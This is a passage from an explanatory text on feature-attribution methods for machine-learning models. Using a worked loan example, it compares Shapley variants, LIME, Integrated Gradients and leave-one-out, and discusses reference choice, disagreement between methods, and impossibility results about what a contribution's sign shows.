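A variant of the two-feature example shows how much an impossible case can distort the contributions. Suppose the model still outputs x₁ whenever the two features are equal, and 0 if only x₂ is 1, but 11 if only x₁ is 1. On real cases it still outputs only 0 or 1. For the case with both features at 1, the marginal rule gives +3 to x₁ and −2.5 to x₂, because half of the reference cases have x₂ at 0 and combining them with x₁ = 1 produces an output of 11. The conditional rule still gives +0.25 to each feature, because the two models give the same output on every case that occurs.

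Both sides can accept that the variant model would output 11 if someone entered the wrong value for x₂, and that this combination of values doesn't occur in the data. They disagree about what an explanation is for. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between marginal and conditional contributions depends on the application. They describe marginal contributions as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data".

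### What the experiments show

The experiments in favor of the marginal rule are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Janzing and colleagues measured both rules' errors on linear models, taking coefficient × (value − mean) as the correct contribution. The marginal rule gives exactly this result for a linear model, so this choice of correct answer almost guaranteed that it would have the smaller error.

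Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by their contributions, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted log odds of default (the scale on which this model is additive) fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. But this test changes one feature while holding the others fixed, which is also how the marginal rule defines a change. The result confirms that marginal contributions identify which inputs move this model, without showing that an applicant who changed her income would see the predicted effect, because her debts might change too.

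They tested the conditional rule against an independent standard. They used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. This makes sense because a gene that the lasso dropped can still be a true cause. However, the ranking measures the importance of genes in general, not their contributions to one prediction. The marginal rule did about as well once they switched to a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculation for the conditional rule took six hours.

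The conditional rule is more useful for finding proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI still received conditional contributions because it correlates with features the model uses. If a lender removes a sensitive feature from its model, the same calculation can show that the predictions still vary with that feature. The researchers concede that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

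### Estimating the conditional average

The conditional rule is also much harder to apply. The applicant in the loan example may not share her exact income or debt ratio with any past applicant. If each of her values is unique in the data, only her own case matches any coalition, so the first feature in every order gets the whole difference and the others get nothing. All three features, including credit history, would then get +8.3 points. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data can make contributions equal in this way. Averaging over similar cases instead of identical ones helps, but the contributions then depend on what counts as similar.

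Recent papers differ on whether the conditional or marginal version is standard, so a reader can't assume that an explanation uses either one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses large pretrained models for tabular data, calls the conditional version standard in Shapley-based explanation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes the marginal version as widely used by practitioners. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default, but it argues for the conditional version if the question is which features carry information about the prediction.

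The marginal rule seems the better default for explaining a single prediction, because a contribution should describe what the model does with its inputs. Chen and colleagues also recommend it for most explanations of models. However, unrealistic combinations of inputs can drive the result, as in the variant with an output of 11, so it is worth checking for them.

### Causal versions

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach. Its value function also sets features to chosen values, but it includes the real-world effects of doing so on the other features. In the original two-feature example, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1 as well, and each feature gets +0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, or if something else causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, so x₁ gets +0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

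The model and the data are the same in each case, so choosing between these answers requires outside knowledge. That requirement is reasonable if the question is what would happen to a person whose circumstances changed. But it would be hard for a lender to meet, because the lender would need a defensible causal diagram of its applicants' finances.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what replaces an absent feature. None was best on every technical measure, and none improved the decisions of the people who reviewed cases with them. The researchers left out causal versions, partly because the requirements of those versions often don't suit systems that must respond within milliseconds.

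### How the reference changes the sign

Even after choosing the marginal rule, an analyst has to choose the population. Take a simpler lender's model that is additive and lowers the risk by one percentage point for each year of credit history. The applicant has 15 years. Compared with all applicants, who average 5 years, her credit history contributes:

−1 × (15 − 5) = −10 points

Compared with approved applicants, who average 20 years, it contributes:

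−1 × (15 − 20) = +5 points

As with the flat, both signs are correct for their own comparison. Here the contribution changes sign once the reference average passes 15 years.

The reference also affects what an audit can find. In Merrick and Taly's moving company example, a second model recommends only men who lift well. Both conditions are necessary, yet for a man who meets them the marginal rule gives +0.05 to being male and +0.45 to lifting. Being male gets so little because it hardly distinguishes him from the reference population, which is 90% male. If the reference is a woman who lifts equally well, being male gets the full +1 and lifting gets 0.

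A woman who suspected discrimination would want that second comparison. Answering her question requires an unrealistic reference, because no woman in the company's data lifts well. The conditional rule was designed to avoid such combinations.

### Averages that hide opposite contributions

A marginal contribution is itself an average. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature's contribution against a population equals the mean of its contributions against each member of that population, taken one at a time as a single reference. This follows from linearity. (It doesn't hold for the conditional rule, where the cases in the average change with the coalition.)

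Large contributions with opposite signs can therefore cancel. If half of the reference applicants have 5 years of credit history and half have 25, the contributions of our applicant's 15 years are −10 and +10. Their mean is zero, the same as for a feature the model does not use.

Merrick and Taly found a case like this in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day contributed only +3 on average, while temperature contributed +47. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases, the hour had the largest contribution of any feature.

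Researchers examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and explained its surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person. Averaged over all the reference cases, education contributed −0.01. They then grouped the reference cases that produced similar contributions. Education contributed +0.08 against one group, with 28% of the cases, and −0.47 against another, with 2%. Readers can learn much more from two or three such groups than from a single mean, although reporting them makes the explanation longer.

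Sampling the reference cases also adds error, separate from the error of sampling orders or coalitions. With 100 reference cases, the estimate for the hour of the day was −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to +15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and +5.1, so the first estimate had the wrong sign. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software issued a warning if a user supplied more than 100 reference cases, presumably because of the computing time.

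### Choosing and disclosing the reference

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average output as a base value because a single reference case can be arbitrary. The average is a sensible default when nobody has a more specific question. Merrick and Taly recommend settling on a specific question first, then choosing a reference to fit it. To explain why an essay received a B+, they would compare it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than every essay. For a rejected loan, they compare the applicant with accepted applicants.

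A poorly chosen reference can produce a large contribution that means very little. In the income model, the person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the dataset. With the dataset as the reference, having no capital gains contributed −0.03. Merrick and Taly also tried drawing every feature evenly from its whole range, which gave almost every reference case a capital gain. The contribution then became −0.79, far larger in size than any other.

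*The many Shapley values for model explanation* suggests giving the reference case the same values as the applicant for anything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then contribute exactly zero, and the explanation focuses on what she could do differently. This helps the applicant if she knows how the reference case was chosen. Otherwise, she may conclude that the model ignores her age, when age contributes zero because the lender chose a reference case of the same age.

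A presentation should therefore describe the reference in words and state the base value next to the prediction. A sentence such as "Compared with approved applicants, who have 20 years of credit history on average, your 15 years raised your estimated risk by 5 points" shows an applicant why a respectable history counted against her. The presentation should also state which features, if any, the reference shares with her case by design, and whether each contribution has the same sign against most of the reference cases or only on average. Expert readers also need the rule for absent features and the number of reference cases.

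Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, but it is meant for researchers and won't reach the applicant. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, put the duty on whoever provides the explanation. They propose that each explanation come with a card stating in plain language which conclusions the explanation supports and which it doesn't. For SHAP, they present several explanations together with information about their stability. Giving the provider this duty seems right, since the provider chose the reference and the applicant usually can't find out what it was.

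## LIME, Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods

Several widely used methods divide a prediction among its features in different ways from the Shapley value. Each method produces one signed number per feature, so their charts look alike, but a positive number means something different in each. The loan table from the Shapley section is enough to calculate most of these attributions.

### Leave-one-out

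Leave-one-out starts from the complete case, removes one feature, records how much the output changes, and puts the feature back before removing the next:

contribution of i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

A positive number means that the output would be lower without the feature. The applicant's risk is 45% with all three features and 20% without debt ratio, so debt ratio gets 45 − 20 = +25. The risk is 25% without income, so income gets +20, and 60% without credit history, so credit history gets −15.

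These numbers sum to 30, although only 25 points separate the applicant from the reference applicant. The sum is 5 points too high because leave-one-out counts all three pairwise interactions (+15, −5 and −5) twice. For example, removing either debt ratio or income removes the 15 points they produce jointly, so those points count toward both features. If two features are redundant, the sum is too low instead, and both features can get zero, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's model, where either of two inputs suffices.

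Leave-one-out is still the most direct way to answer the question "would my risk have been lower without this one thing?" It also requires only 31 evaluations of v for thirty features.

### Break-down

A break-down method adds the features in one chosen order and reports the change in the prediction at each step. Adding debt ratio, then income, then credit history gives contributions of +15, +25 and −15, which sum to 25. The reverse order gives the same total, but credit history gets −5, income +5 and debt ratio +25.

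A positive number here means that the output rose when this feature was added to those already included. Income's contribution is five times as large in one order as in the other, because the feature added later gets all of any interaction. Readers therefore need to know the order, and whoever prepares the explanation should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise a lender could, with correct arithmetic, make income look like either the main reason for a refusal or a minor one.

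### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the model near one case with a linear model, whose coefficients serve as the explanation:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by randomly removing some of its parts, such as words from a text or patches from an image.
2. Run the model on every copy.
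3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a limited number of parts so that people can read the result.

If f is the model and g the linear approximation, the fit minimizes:

sum over copies z of exp(−distance(z)² / σ²) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The constant σ sets the width of the neighborhood. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME gives positive weights to sneezing and headache and a negative weight to the absence of fatigue.

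In this form, a positive coefficient means that including a part raises the output near the case. For numerical data, LIME can vary the feature values, and the coefficient is then a local slope, the change in output per unit of the feature. In the flat-price model, the coefficient for floor area would be +€5,000 per square metre for every flat, even though floor area contributed −€50,000 to the price of the small flat.

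LIME's coefficients need not sum to the difference between the outputs for the case and the reference, because the fit doesn't have to be exact for either. Suppose we fit a line to all eight outputs in the loan table and halve a coalition's weight for every absent feature. The coefficients are +21.7 for debt ratio, +16.7 for income and −11.7 for credit history, which sum to 26.7. With equal weights they are +20, +15 and −10, which match the Shapley values only because the example has no three-way interaction. As the neighborhood narrows, they approach the leave-one-out values of +25, +20 and −15. The coefficients therefore depend on the neighborhood's width, a setting that most readers will never see.

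The random copies add further variation. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues were more cautious about the linear fit. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, so they suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. This is good advice because a poor fit is one of the few attribution problems that software can detect without being given the right answer.

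### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient at the case being explained can miss a feature's effect. In the paper's example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the output is 1 higher than at the reference, x = 0, but the gradient is zero because the output no longer changes with x.

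Integrated Gradients instead follows a straight line from the reference r to the case x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point r + α(x − r)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole difference in output. A positive contribution means that moving this feature from its reference value, in step with all the others, raised the output on balance.

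The contributions sum to f(x) − f(r), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough, even for images with thousands of pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues also compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value. In their example, a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). The first number is the smaller one all along the straight line between them, so Integrated Gradients gives it +1 and the second number 0. The Shapley value is calculated by changing the numbers one at a time, in both orders, and averaging the effects. In either order, the first change leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each number gets +½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over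 the other.

The loan table doesn't determine the Integrated Gradients values, because they depend on the model's outputs at points between the reference and the applicant. For one simple model that fits the table, they equal the Shapley values. Let d, i and h run from 0 at the reference applicant's values to 1 at our applicant's:

risk = 20 + 15d + 10i − 5h + 15di − 5dh − 5ih

The gradient for debt ratio is 15 + 15i − 5h. Along the line it rises steadily from 15 to 25, so it averages 20. A model that had the same outputs as this one on all eight coalitions but curved differently between them could give a different result.

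The original paper argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples, and proves uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. As with the Shapley value, the user still has to choose the reference.

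### Relevance propagation and weight of evidence

Layer-wise relevance propagation also explains neural networks, but it works backward from the output. Each neuron passes its share of the output to the neurons that feed it, according to a fixed rule, until the shares reach the input features. A positive share means that the feature supported the output under that rule. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the result depends on the network's internal structure. Two networks with identical outputs for every possible input can get different contributions. This is a drawback for an applicant, who has no interest in the structure of the lender's network, but perhaps less of one for an engineer who wants to know how the network computes its output.

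Weight of evidence compares how common a piece of information is in two groups. If low incomes are twice as common among people who default as among people who repay, a low income has a weight of ln 2, or about +0.69, toward default. For someone with a 20% risk of default (odds of 1:4), a low income doubles the odds to 1:2 and raises the risk to 33%. The signed terms in the naive Bayes charts of the first section are weights of evidence.

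### Interaction values

The results for the loan applicant can now go side by side:

| Method | Debt ratio | Income | Credit history | Sum | A feature's share of each interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +20 | +15 | −10 | 25 | Half |
| Leave-one-out | +25 | +20 | −15 | 30 | All |
| Break-down, debt ratio first | +15 | +25 | −15 | 25 | All if added later, otherwise none |
| Break-down, credit history first | +25 | +5 | −5 | 25 | All if added later, otherwise none |
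| LIME-style fit, weight halved per absent feature | +21.7 | +16.7 | −11.7 | 26.7 | Two thirds |

Every row uses the same separate effects (+15, +10 and −5) and the same three interactions, and differs only in how it divides the interactions among the features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves a general version of this. Under mild conditions, three choices fully determine any method that works by removing features: which behavior of the model to explain, how to split the output into separate and joint effects, and what share of each effect every feature gets.

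An explanation can avoid the third choice by reporting the interactions themselves. With the separate effects and interactions from the Shapley section, the full explanation for the loan applicant is:

25 = 15 (debt ratio) + 10 (income) − 5 (credit history) + 15 (debt ratio with income) − 5 (debt ratio with credit history) − 5 (income with credit history)

A positive interaction means that two features together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, whether or not either one raises it alone. The interaction of −5 between debt ratio and credit history means that a good history lowers the risk by 10 points for someone with this applicant's debt ratio, but by only 5 points for the reference applicant.

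This version shows the applicant that 15 of her 25 extra points come from having high debts and a low income at the same time, which single contributions hide. But she now has six numbers to read instead of three, and the list grows quickly with more features. Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. In practice, an interaction method stops at pairs or triples, and to keep the total correct, it must divide any larger joint effects among the terms it reports. This again requires choosing how to divide them, though the choice usually affects the results less.

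*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source Python package that calculates Shapley values and Shapley interactions of any order. The package includes an algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, for tree models built with XGBoost and LightGBM, and can also show interactions in the predictions of language and image models. *shapr* (2025) introduces an R and Python package for conditional Shapley values and reports that almost all other Shapley software calculates only marginal values.

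### How far methods disagree

The signs are the same in all five rows of the loan table, but the main reason for the high risk is income in the third row and debt ratio in the others. Real models can produce much larger differences.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nineteen counted a difference in sign as a disagreement. One described a loan denial for which one method gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one. Almost none compared the sizes of the contributions, because 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods weren't comparable.

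The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare each method's top k features, the ones with the largest absolute values:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k that both methods list.
- *Rank agreement* is the share that both list in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* is the share that both list with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

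The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. The break-down that adds debt ratio, then credit history, then income gives them contributions of +15, −10 and +20. Its top two features match those of the Shapley values and have the same signs, but their order is reversed, so feature agreement and sign agreement are 1 and rank agreement is 0.

None of the six measures shows only how often two methods give a feature opposite signs. If two methods share three of their top five features and give all three the same sign, sign agreement is still only 0.6 because the other two features differ. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement roughly corrects for this.

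Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods on tabular data, news articles and images. One of their models was a neural network that predicted the risk category of criminal defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of loan applicants with twenty features, and they disagreed even more on the news articles. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same position in both rankings.

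On images, by contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92, so they gave the same sign to roughly 97% of the patches that both listed. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that worked on single pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

Newer measurements provide limited information about signs. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP with LIME on a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but only one of their top three. The rank correlation among the eight was 0.43, which could be due to chance with so few features. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings reflect average importance over many applicants, so they can't show how often the methods contradict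 each other about one person.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares several methods on tabular data, but converts all contributions to absolute values first. That is reasonable for finding relevant features, but a method could get every sign wrong without lowering its score. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares its own method, FLEX, with the feature importances stored inside classifiers. The highest rank correlation for any combination in the study was 0.44. Stored importances typically describe a model as a whole and have no sign, so this comparison doesn't test the direction of contributions either.

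### Error or different questions

Some disagreement between methods is sampling error, because LIME and sampled Shapley values vary from run to run. Repeating the calculation shows how much they vary. Krishna and colleagues largely ruled out this error for the defendants by increasing the number of samples until the results settled and by calculating the Shapley values from all 128 coalitions.

A comparison can also go wrong when the methods explain different outputs. One may explain the probability of default and another its log odds, and the same change in the prediction can have a very different size on each scale. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore requires all methods in a comparison to explain the same number.

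Most of the remaining disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The gradient methods in Krishna and colleagues' tests are good evidence for this. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Pairs taken across these two groups disagreed strongly. We would expect this from their definitions, because the first two methods measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by the feature's difference from a reference value (zero, for gradient times input).

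*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement between attribution methods as a difference caused by how they replace absent features or treat interactions. Even a feature that enters the model linearly can get different values if it depends on other features, for example under the marginal and conditional rules. The GRANITE method then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods may instead approximate complex models badly, each producing a different false explanation. They found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression. This fits their suggestion but also the other account, because neural networks can contain interactions that the methods divide differently. A poor linear fit by LIME would be a real error, whereas all five rows of the loan table are correct calculations from the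 same eight outputs.

Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct to be usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right about the methods, but the people who use them are still responsible for describing the results correctly. A lender that reports a local slope as the amount by which income raised an applicant's risk has given a wrong answer, even if the slope is accurate.

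Users seldom choose an attribution method based on what it measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. In a third of cases, their reasons concerned the method's theory or its publication date. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, half used personal rules of thumb and five had no way of resolving them.

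Averaging the methods doesn't help much. Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP and LIME scores in their own system and concluded that combining two rankings with different orders produces an artifact of the scaling, not a real consensus. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This may be useful to someone who can choose the model, but it can't establish what an existing model did. *XALIGN* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as a source of insight. That is sensible for a developer because, for example, a large gap between leave-one-out and Shapley values points to strong interactions.

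An applicant needs one explanation, from a method chosen for her question before anyone saw the results. Tests of faithfulness might narrow the choice of method, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that the proposed metrics also disagree with one another.

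## What the sign of a contribution does and does not say

Debt ratio's contribution of +20 supports a narrow claim. Averaged over all orders, replacing the reference applicant's debt ratio with this applicant's raised the predicted risk by 20 points. The claim compares two debt ratios, hers and the reference applicant's, and covers no others. Still, a positive average requires at least one positive change, so her debt ratio must have raised the output in at least one coalition. The model must also use debt ratio, provided that the method fills in absent features from a single reference or by the marginal rule. (The conditional rule can give a contribution to a feature the model ignores.)

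Readers tend to draw further conclusions from the sign. Four of the most natural ones fail on examples small enough to check by hand.

### Raising the feature

A feature can have a positive contribution even when raising it would lower the output. Take a model with one feature, f(x) = x², a reference of 0 and a case with x = −2. The contribution is f(−2) − f(0) = +4. But the slope at x = −2 is −4, so raising x lowers the output, for example from 4 to 1 when x rises to −1. Suppose x is the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than 20 °C, and f is the energy needed to bring it to 20 °C. In a room at 18 °C, the temperature makes a positive contribution to the energy needed, but a slightly warmer room would need less.

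*Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* describes a feature with a positive attribution as one that "generally increases" the model's output, which in that paper is a patient's risk. This is defensible if "generally" refers to the average over coalitions, but a doctor could easily think it means that higher values of the feature are riskier. The section on graphs describes an experiment in which readers made this mistake.

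The conclusion fails even for a linear model if the feature is below its reference value, as the small flat's floor area was. The sign of the contribution alone doesn't give the direction of the effect, but in a linear model we can recover it by dividing the contribution by the feature's difference from its reference value. For the flat, −€50,000 / −10 m² gives the coefficient of €5,000 per square metre.

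Which side of the reference a value falls on matters in the same way for *monotone* models, in which raising a feature never moves the output in the wrong direction. Suppose the output never falls as income rises, and the reference is a single case. An income above the reference income can't get a negative Shapley value, and an income below it can't get a positive one. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) describes a related guarantee for Shapley values with a single reference, which is that a feature's contribution rises with its value if the model is monotone in that feature and everything else stays fixed.

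Integrated Gradients lacks this guarantee. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two numbers and the reference is (0, 0), changing the case from (2, 3) to (4, 3) raises the output from 2 to 3. The first number's Shapley value rises from +1 to +1.5, but its Integrated Gradients contribution falls from +2 to 0, because the second number is now the smaller one everywhere on the line between the reference and the case.

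Contributions are more predictable when a model is monotonic, but they add little for someone deciding what to change. Anyone who knows that a model's risk estimate never rises with income already knows that a raise could only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

### A contribution of zero

A zero seems to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Consider a model with two features, A and B:

| Features present | Output |
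|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 20 |
| Both | 10 |

Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither feature, 10 with only A, 20 with only B, and 10 with both. A adds 10 if it comes first and subtracts 10 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is zero. B's is +10, the whole difference between the outputs with both features and with neither. Yet removing A when both are present would raise the output to 20, while removing B would leave it at 10. Reporting the interaction of −20 between A and B would show that A affects the output despite its Shapley value of zero.

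The null player axiom gives a zero to any feature that never changes the output, but a feature that does change the output can also get a zero. This happens when the case has the reference value for that feature, or when the feature's contributions against different reference cases cancel. An auditor who finds that gender contributed nothing to one person's prediction has therefore not shown that the model ignores gender.

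This error can affect important decisions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a 2021 study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials. The researchers in that study interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone aren't enough to show this.

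### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these failures are not confined to odd examples. Their theorem concerns someone who sees a feature's contribution for one case and wants to infer how the output changes as the feature varies within some neighborhood of its current value. The person has two possibilities in mind, for example that the risk rises with income or that it falls. The theorem has four premises:

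- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
- It satisfies a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behavior inside the neighborhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.
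- The reference includes values of the feature outside the neighborhood.

Under these premises, no rule for reading the contribution has a better guarantee than random guessing. Let the rule's *sensitivity* be its lowest probability of recognizing the first behavior in any model that has it, and its *specificity* the same for the second. The theorem states that:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1 without looking at the model.

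The proof works by bending the model where the person isn't looking. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000, the reference applicant earns €50,000, and they are otherwise identical. Here are three possible models:

| | Risk at €30,000 | Effect of a small raise | Risk at €50,000 | Income's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 35% | Lowers the risk | 20% | +15 |
| Model 2 | 35% | Raises the risk | 20% | +15 |
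| Model 3 | 35% | Lowers the risk | 45% | −10 |

In model 2, the risk rises with income up to €35,000 and then falls. Income has the same contribution in models 1 and 2, but a raise changes the risk in opposite directions. Models 1 and 3 can be identical around €30,000 and still give contributions with opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behavior inside the neighborhood and any number, some model behaves that way and gives that number as the contribution.

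The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they satisfy both completeness and linearity, so it does not show that these two properties conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a result about properties that do conflict: no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, or strongly correlated. The paper describes the two results as complementary.

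### From the worst case to trained models

The theorem holds for every model in the class, including ones that no lender would train, so it leaves open how often the sign is misleading in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues first average over a simple class of models, axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable reference, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, if n is 2 and the reference values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the contribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

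They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range in each direction and checked whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output. They tried to predict the answer from the feature's contribution, using 40 different thresholds. They also tried to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method was much better than chance on images. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no summary figure for how far they are from chance.

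The first task was harder than necessary because the prediction used the contribution's sign and size but ignored whether the feature was above or below its reference value. For the small flat, such a rule would predict that more floor area lowers the price, even though the model is linear. This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, since no value can be below the minimum. This objection does not apply to the theorem, which allows the rule to take the case and the reference into account.

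### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, since dividing a feature's contribution by its difference from the reference gives the slope. It also doesn't apply to models known to be monotone in a given direction, because they can't bend as model 2 does. Additive models are not exempt in general, since the models in the proof are themselves additive, with a separate curve for each feature. The theorem assumes features that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. Their proof covers the marginal version of SHAP, and they leave the conditional version to future work.

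Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if learning it, when we already know the model's prediction for that case, makes the set of models we still consider possible less complex. They measure complexity by how well the set can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

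In additive models built from deep trees, the sign of a contribution also doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature's value changed. This is surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's part of an additive model exactly. However, SHAP gives that part only at the feature's current value, relative to the average, and a deep tree's output can be almost anything at the next value.

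Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. This is too strong for an applicant who only wants to know how her score came to differ from the reference applicant's, since the contributions still divide up that difference. It seems right for someone who wants to predict what the model would do with other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the developer guarantees that they change only slowly within a stated distance of the case and that the model is nowhere too steep.

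Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is simpler. Anyone who wants to know what the model would do with a different input should run it on that input. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, they sample n values from the neighborhood and look for a change of at least ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the neighborhood's radius and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If L is 1, δ is 5% and ε is 1%, five runs detect sensitivity to one feature with a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features. Testing one specific change, such as a €1,000 raise for an applicant, takes only one run.

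### Advice on what to change

A contribution compares the applicant with a reference, so it is not enough for advice, which has to name a change and its result. Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, uses contributions to search for such changes. To explain why a case did not get the desired class, the method selects the features with negative Shapley values for that class. It replaces their values with those from similar cases, runs the classifier on each modified case, and keeps the ones that get the desired class. For an iris flower with petals 1.4 cm long, the method found that petal lengths between 3.0 and 4.0 cm would change the predicted species.

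The advice is reliable about the model because the last step runs the classifier. The Shapley values only narrow the search, and they can exclude the best option. In the example with A and B, removing A would raise the output, but the method wouldn't test any removal because neither contribution is negative. Similarly, our loan applicant's credit history already counts in her favor, but a longer one might lower her risk further. A lender that wants to give advice should test possible changes directly, starting with those that applicants can make.

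### Probability and log-odds

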